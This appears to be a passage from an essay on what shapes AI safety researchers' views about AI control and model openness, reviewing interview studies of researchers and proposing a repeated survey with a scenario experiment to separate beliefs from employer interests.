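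Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was probably safest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed it. But nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so some of them presumably expected signing to harm them. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed for Altman's return in 2023 doesn't help separate beliefs from interests, because loyalty to him and the planned sale of their shares both gave them reason to sign.

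Researchers who move between employers with different policies can also show whether beliefs change with the job. Yann LeCun argued for open models during his years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left in late 2025, when Meta was already retreating from openness, and kept arguing for it as the head of his own start-up. This is evidence against the idea that researchers simply adopt their employer's position. But LeCun had defended openness publicly for so long that changing his mind would have been embarrassing, and a start-up has an interest in free access to other people's models.

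The interest account can explain any behaviour if reputation counts as an interest. A defender could then reply that Kokotajlo gained a reputation for integrity and that LeCun protected his. The account can be tested only if its defenders specify the interest beforehand, such as the value of a person's shares or the proportion of the employer's revenue that comes from closed models.

### What researchers learn from one another

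Employers are one possible common cause. Researchers may also learn a belief and the measure that goes with it from the same friends, forums and reading lists, often before they have a job.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described how this might happen in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argued that several overlapping communities had merged into one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They examined four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In the paper's opening example, an imaginary computer science student joins a reading group, chooses a career through the community, and ends up building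 language models at a technology company.

If that example is typical, comparing people with the same employer wouldn't be enough, because colleagues may have come through different communities. Money mattered too. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded many of the community's projects through its Future Fund, which dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues noted that the community remained strong afterwards, which suggests that its members weren't there only for that money, although it had other wealthy donors. The paper is about how shared ideas form and spread, and it doesn't measure whether any one member's belief about control led them to prefer secrecy or openness.

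*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, gives some idea of how insiders saw the same problem. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts, all of whom took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members didn't think enough for themselves. Three complained that it was too close to the leading companies, where researchers might have a stake in their employer reaching AGI first and might be bound by contract not to criticise it. These counts are minimums, since McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone.

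One of them, Nora Belrose, drew an unusually clear link between a belief and a safety measure. She thought AI was more likely to cause disaster by concentrating wealth and power (about 5%) than by taking over (about 1%), so she wanted everyone to have their own AI and favoured open source, though she accepted that this would make misuse somewhat easier. She also worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit known for publishing open models. Her employer's work fit both her belief and her preferred measure, and we can't tell from a single interview which came first. The same is true of Evan Hubinger, who defended responsible scaling policies and worked at Anthropic, which had published the first one.

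Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022 come closer to following people over time. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and more than two thirds were academics. At some point in the interview, 55 accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this was dangerous. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work.

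So a change of belief often didn't lead to action. Of 55 people who discussed whether they might work on alignment, only 13 were potentially interested, and others said they had different priorities or skills. Gates was more likely to ask people who had found the arguments convincing, so interest among all 97 may have been lower. There was no comparison group, people reported their own changes, and the conversations were about dangerous AI, not about who would control it. The 15% is weak evidence that beliefs can affect conduct.

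Much has changed since these studies. Only 41% of Gates's participants had heard of AI alignment, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. An interviewer in 2026 would find far fewer people new to the subject. One of McLean's participants blamed the field's past neglect of policy partly on a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, an online community that had long worried about AI. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies were asking the US government for help. The field's insularity may have lasted longer than that mistrust. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* still describes an intellectual ecosystem largely separate from universities. The conflict of interest has probably grown, since many more safety researchers now work for companies, and Anthropic's staff hold shares that trade on a public market.

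### A study that could separate the explanations

To tell the four explanations apart, someone would have to question the same people repeatedly. A team could recruit 2,000 researchers, including students who haven't yet taken a first job, and survey them every six months for three years. Each survey would ask:

- who would decide whether to release a dangerous model if a company's leaders, its board and the government disagreed, this year and in five years
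- how likely an equivalent model is to spread within a year
- which measures the person prefers for a particular model
- where the person works, whether they are looking for another job, and how much of their wealth depends on an employer

The timing of changes in beliefs and preferred measures would help distinguish these explanations. If people already share their future colleagues' beliefs before they start looking for a job, self-selection is the likely reason. If their beliefs and preferences change only after the move, employer influence is more likely. If people adopt beliefs to justify the measures they prefer, their preferences should change before their beliefs. If beliefs shape preferences, beliefs should change first, even among people who never change jobs.

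The study would need enough people who change jobs. If 1,000 people were still answering after three years, 700 might have stayed where they were and 100 might have moved from universities or open developers to companies with closed models. With those numbers, and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's first and last answers, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in how much the two groups changed. With only 20 such moves, the difference would have to be about 0.64 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, so a small study would miss all but a large effect.

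Job moves aren't random, however. A researcher who watches a board fail to remove a chief executive may change her mind about corporate governance and resign in the same month. The team could deal with part of this problem by adding an experiment to each survey. Everyone would read about a company whose new model can find serious software flaws, with three details chosen at random:

- whether the final decision belongs to a founder with most of the votes, a board that can dismiss the chief executive, or a government agency
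- whether a rival will publish an equivalent model in one month or in two years
- whether the company is the respondent's own employer or a competitor

Respondents would then choose whether to publish the model, withhold it or share it with a government. If beliefs about control affect that choice, answers should change depending on who decides, even though the model is equally dangerous each time. If interests affect it, people should answer differently when the company is their own. If 40% withheld the model when a founder decides and 55% did when a board decides, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

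In an experiment, Field tried to change experts' actual beliefs and barely succeeded. With a scenario, participants only have to suppose that something is true. Some will refuse, since a person who thinks boards never control founders may not accept a story in which one does, so researchers should also ask participants how believable each scenario was. The scenario experiment can show that a belief about control is able to change a preference, but only the repeated surveys can show whether this happens in people's working lives.

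Honest answers would be difficult to get. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Employees might be just as guarded in a survey that their managers could see. A team outside the companies would have to hold the answers and publish nothing that could identify anyone, which is hard when only a few dozen people make a particular move.

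Even fewer people decide on releases, and most of them would probably not take part. Historians of their decisions will depend on private documents like OpenAI's early emails, which outsiders can read only because two of the founders went to court.
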